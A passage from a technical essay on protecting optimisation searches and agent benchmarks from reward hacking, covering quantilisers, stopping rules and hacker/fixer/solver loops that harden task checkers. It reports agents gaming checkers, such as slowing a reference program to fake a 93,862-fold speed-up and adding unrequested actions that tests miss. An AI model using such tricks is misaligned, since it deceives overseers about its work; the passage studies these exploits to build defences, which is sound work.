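In DSAGE, a level that scores well because the surrogate's prediction is wrong gets into the temporary archive, but the simulator corrects its score before it can enter the final archive. The simulator's result also gives the surrogate a training example from a region where its predictions were wrong. In mazes and Mario levels, DSAGE found better and more varied collections than searches without a surrogate.

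This correction works reliably only for overestimates. If the surrogate underestimates a good level, the program may never simulate it, which would leave the error uncorrected. The simulator's own faults also remain, because its results are taken as correct in the final archive.

### Selecting less strongly

Stopping early limits how far a search can exploit its proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues (2023), gives a rule for when to stop. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each state. A reward function is then the direction in that space in which reward increases fastest.

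If the designers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, any step less than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction must also increase the true reward. Training can usually follow the proxy closely at first, but it has to turn when it reaches the limits of what a policy can do. If θ is 30°, the stopping rule ends training once the next step would be 60° or more from the proxy's direction.

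This rule guarantees that the true reward never falls, but it may stop training well before further training would do harm. It also needs an upper limit on θ, which designers of environments seldom have, and a search over programs has no comparable geometry. A practical substitute is to check some of the current winners at intervals and stop when too many are degenerate. An archive makes this easier because it has a winner in every cell. If 10% of those winners are degenerate, a random sample of 20 will include at least one 88% of the time.

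In the rare-exploit calculation, even the best stopping time gave a winner with an average target value of only about 1.6.

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, can do slightly better. Instead of taking the highest-scoring candidate, it draws one at random from the top fraction q. Let p be the share of exploits among all candidates. The chance of drawing an exploit is

P(exploit | top q) = P(exploit and top q) / q ≤ p / q

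The inequality holds because the top fraction can't contain more exploits than there are in total. A quantiliser therefore increases the share of exploits by a factor of at most 1/q, regardless of what the exploits look like or how high they score. With p = 0.1% and q = 1%, the chance of picking an exploit is at most 10%.

The table applies this to the same model, in which every exploit scores above all ordinary candidates and the limit is therefore reached.

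| How the search picks a winner | Chance of an exploit | Winner's average target value | The same if no exploits exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| At random from the top 0.2% | 50% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Highest of 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 | 2.7 |

The last column shows that if the proxy has no exploits, drawing from the top 1% achieves almost a third less than choosing the highest-scoring candidate. The best q also depends on p, which designers rarely know.

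In an archive, the program can apply the rule within each cell by drawing the elite from the top ten candidates instead of taking the highest-scoring one. With 100 independent candidates per cell, this reduces the number of exploits from nine or ten per 100 elites to about one, but it also lowers the average target value from 1.6 to 1.2.

The limit of 1/q applies to a single round of selection. If the program breeds new candidates from the winners and draws again, the second round starts with a larger share of exploits. Two rounds at q = 1% could multiply the original share by up to 10,000, so for p = 0.1% the limit is no longer useful. Quantilising therefore suits a search that draws fresh candidates each time much better than it suits MAP-Elites.

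### Attacking and repairing the checker

A more direct guard is to find the checker's flaws and fix them. Zhong and colleagues, whose audit found 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks exploitable, automated this with three language-model agents:

1. A hacker tries to pass the checker without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the checker so that it rejects the hacker's trick.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the program discards the change.
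4. The hacker attacks the repaired checker, and the cycle repeats until it finds no new trick or the budget runs out.

They gave the hacker the checker's code, which an agent would not normally see. This helped on KernelBench, where agents have to write fast programs for graphics chips. In one task, a hacker that could read the code slowed down the reference program that the submission had to beat, and the checker recorded a 93,862-fold speed-up. None of 49 attempts without the code found this trick.

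Zhong and colleagues hardened only some of the 323 tasks. They repaired the checker that the KernelBench tasks share and the checkers of 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks. They then attacked the repaired checkers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that had made the repairs.

| Checker | Attacks that succeed without hints | Attacks that succeed with published tricks | Honest attempts that pass |
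|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, original | 76% | 62% | 98% |
| KernelBench, output of the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KernelBench, after an extra correction | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, original | 39% | 50% | 76% |
| Terminal Bench, repaired | 17% | 39% | 65% |

The second row shows why the solver matters. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues had replaced it with a fixed reference solution to save computation. The repairs blocked a standard function that honest solutions use but the reference solution does not, so the loop did not detect the problem. A final round of corrections, in which the fixer was given the honest solutions that had failed, removed the excessive restrictions without making the attacks possible again.

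On Terminal Bench, a language model acted as the solver, but the repaired checkers still rejected about one in seven of the honest attempts that would have passed before the repair. In one task, a new test compared a program's gradients with a reference. It stopped agents from faking success but also rejected legitimate solutions that had changed the function being optimised.

Some flaws cannot be fixed at this level. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test container, this leaves the same traces as only deleting the file, so no checker there can detect whether the agent overwrote it first.

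An attack loop also misses flaws that its hacker has no reason to seek. A hacker looking for ways to avoid the work would ignore the duplicate payment requests that Abrich planted in correct runs, and an audit for unexpected increases in reward would miss them too. The repaired checker, which counted the new records, still passed all 13 earlier agent runs that the original had passed, including one that had also started playing music nobody had asked for.

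Jiang and colleagues repair whole environments in LegoEnv, which assembles simulated business tasks from reusable parts. When a capable model fails a task eight times, another agent looks for the cause. If a part is at fault, its repair carries over to every later environment that uses it. One round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments, meaning those where the model succeeded at least once in eight attempts, from 71.6% to 88.3%. The 997 repairs in that round had 33 underlying causes. Most of these causes were ambiguous types of check or faulty instructions to the agent that builds the environments.

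About 777 of the 997 repaired environments (78%) became solvable. Some might have been solved without repair, because the model got eight new attempts. If the model solves a sound task 5% of the time, it will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, and then succeed at least once in the next eight attempts 34% of the time. A control group of unrepaired tasks would have shown how much the new attempts contributed. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a 78% success rate, especially since the agent had found a specific fault in each of these environments.

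### When a guard becomes part of the proxy

The main objection to all these guards is that the search adapts to them. A candidate wins by scoring high and passing the filter, so the score and the filter together become the new proxy, and the search will find whatever satisfies both. The clearest example is the image classifiers described earlier, which evolved images could still fool after fourteen rounds of retraining.

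In the rare-exploit calculation, a filter that catches 99% of exploits would reduce their frequency from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The chance that an exploit wins a search of 10,000 independent candidates would then fall from over 99.9% to 9.5%, but it would rise to 63% with 100,000 candidates. The filter therefore allows a search 100 times as large at the same risk. In MAP-Elites, an exploit that gets past the filter can also produce offspring that pass it.

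Combining guards multiplies their effect when their weaknesses are unrelated. If the program applies this filter and then draws from the top 1%, the chance of picking an exploit is at most 0.1%. A second filter adds almost nothing if it misses the same exploits as the first.

One reply to the objection is to keep an evaluator out of the search and use it only to judge the result. In one version of Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench experiment, the hacker could not read the checker's code and the tasks did not share repairs. After two rounds the hacker found no more tricks, so the loop labeled the checker robust. Claude Opus 4.7, which had played no part in the loop, still succeeded in 61% of its attacks, the same rate as before the repairs. Only this outside test showed the designers that the repairs had failed against that attacker.

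For the mazes, designers could keep a second maze program and one strong agent out of the search and use them only to evaluate the results. The search would then waste some effort on mazes that these evaluators would have rejected. The evaluators also become less independent of the search each time designers use them to choose between results. If designers run the search 20 times and keep the archive that does best on the held-out evaluators, they have also selected for those evaluators' errors.

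Another defense is to search for attacks again after every repair. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, compared this with a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks. They first moved each checker into a separate workspace that received only the files the agent was supposed to produce. Each proposed repair then had to pass a review, accept known honest solutions and let a new solver complete the task. The smaller model GPT-5.6-Luna made the repairs, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 attacked the repaired checkers on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

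| Checkers | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without the code | Attacks that succeed with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| In a separate workspace | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, tested on honest solutions | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, untested | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Up to 15 rounds, tested | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Up to 15 rounds, untested | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

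Repeated search with tested repairs did better than a single untested repair in every column. It also had more chances to make repairs, so the comparison does not isolate the value of fresh attacks. One task shows more clearly how fresh attacks help. An attack disabled a function the checker used to compare numbers, so the fixer wrote a replacement. The next attack overwrote the replacement, and the fixer moved the comparison into the tests themselves. The single repair left the original function in use, and Opus 5 succeeded in all three attacks on that version. It succeeded in none of three attacks on the repeatedly repaired version.

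The gains shrank over time. Attacks without access to the code succeeded 18.3% of the time after two rounds, 13.1% after five and 12.1% at the end. An attacker that could read the code still succeeded in most attempts. Fresh search therefore makes exploits harder to find, but 15 rounds did not produce a secure checker.

Zeng and colleagues also report that Opus 5 could at first exploit 295 tasks across three collections, and that after the repairs it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. Three failures are weak evidence for any one task, since an attack that works 20% of the time fails three times in a row about half the time. The starting figures are also uncertain, because Zeng and colleagues count 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, while Zhong and colleagues count 323 out of 1,968 for what appears to be the same audit, with the same 3,632 cheating runs.

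### Sound environments that the guards reject

Small losses add up when a search uses several guards. If each of five guards independently rejects 10% of sound environments, only 59% remain. The losses fall mainly on hard environments, because many guards reject an environment as broken when agents repeatedly fail in it. A designer could end up with an archive of valid levels from which a strong agent learns nothing.

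The solver test in an attack loop adds to this bias. Before starting the loop, Zhong and colleagues excluded tasks that their solver had failed four times, and Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that the smaller model could solve. This makes sense when a solver has to confirm that honest solutions still pass after a repair. But the hardest tasks, where a model may be most likely to take a shortcut, then keep their original checkers.

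Setting doubtful environments aside is usually better than deleting them. Jiang and colleagues kept the sound tasks that their model could not solve, along with 220 repaired environments in which it had still not succeeded. They then included those 220 in reinforcement learning, where the model attempted each one 16 times over the whole run. It solved 48 at least once, and half of those first successes came after about a third of the training. The other 172 remained unsolved, and one cannot tell from the failures alone which of them are impossible.
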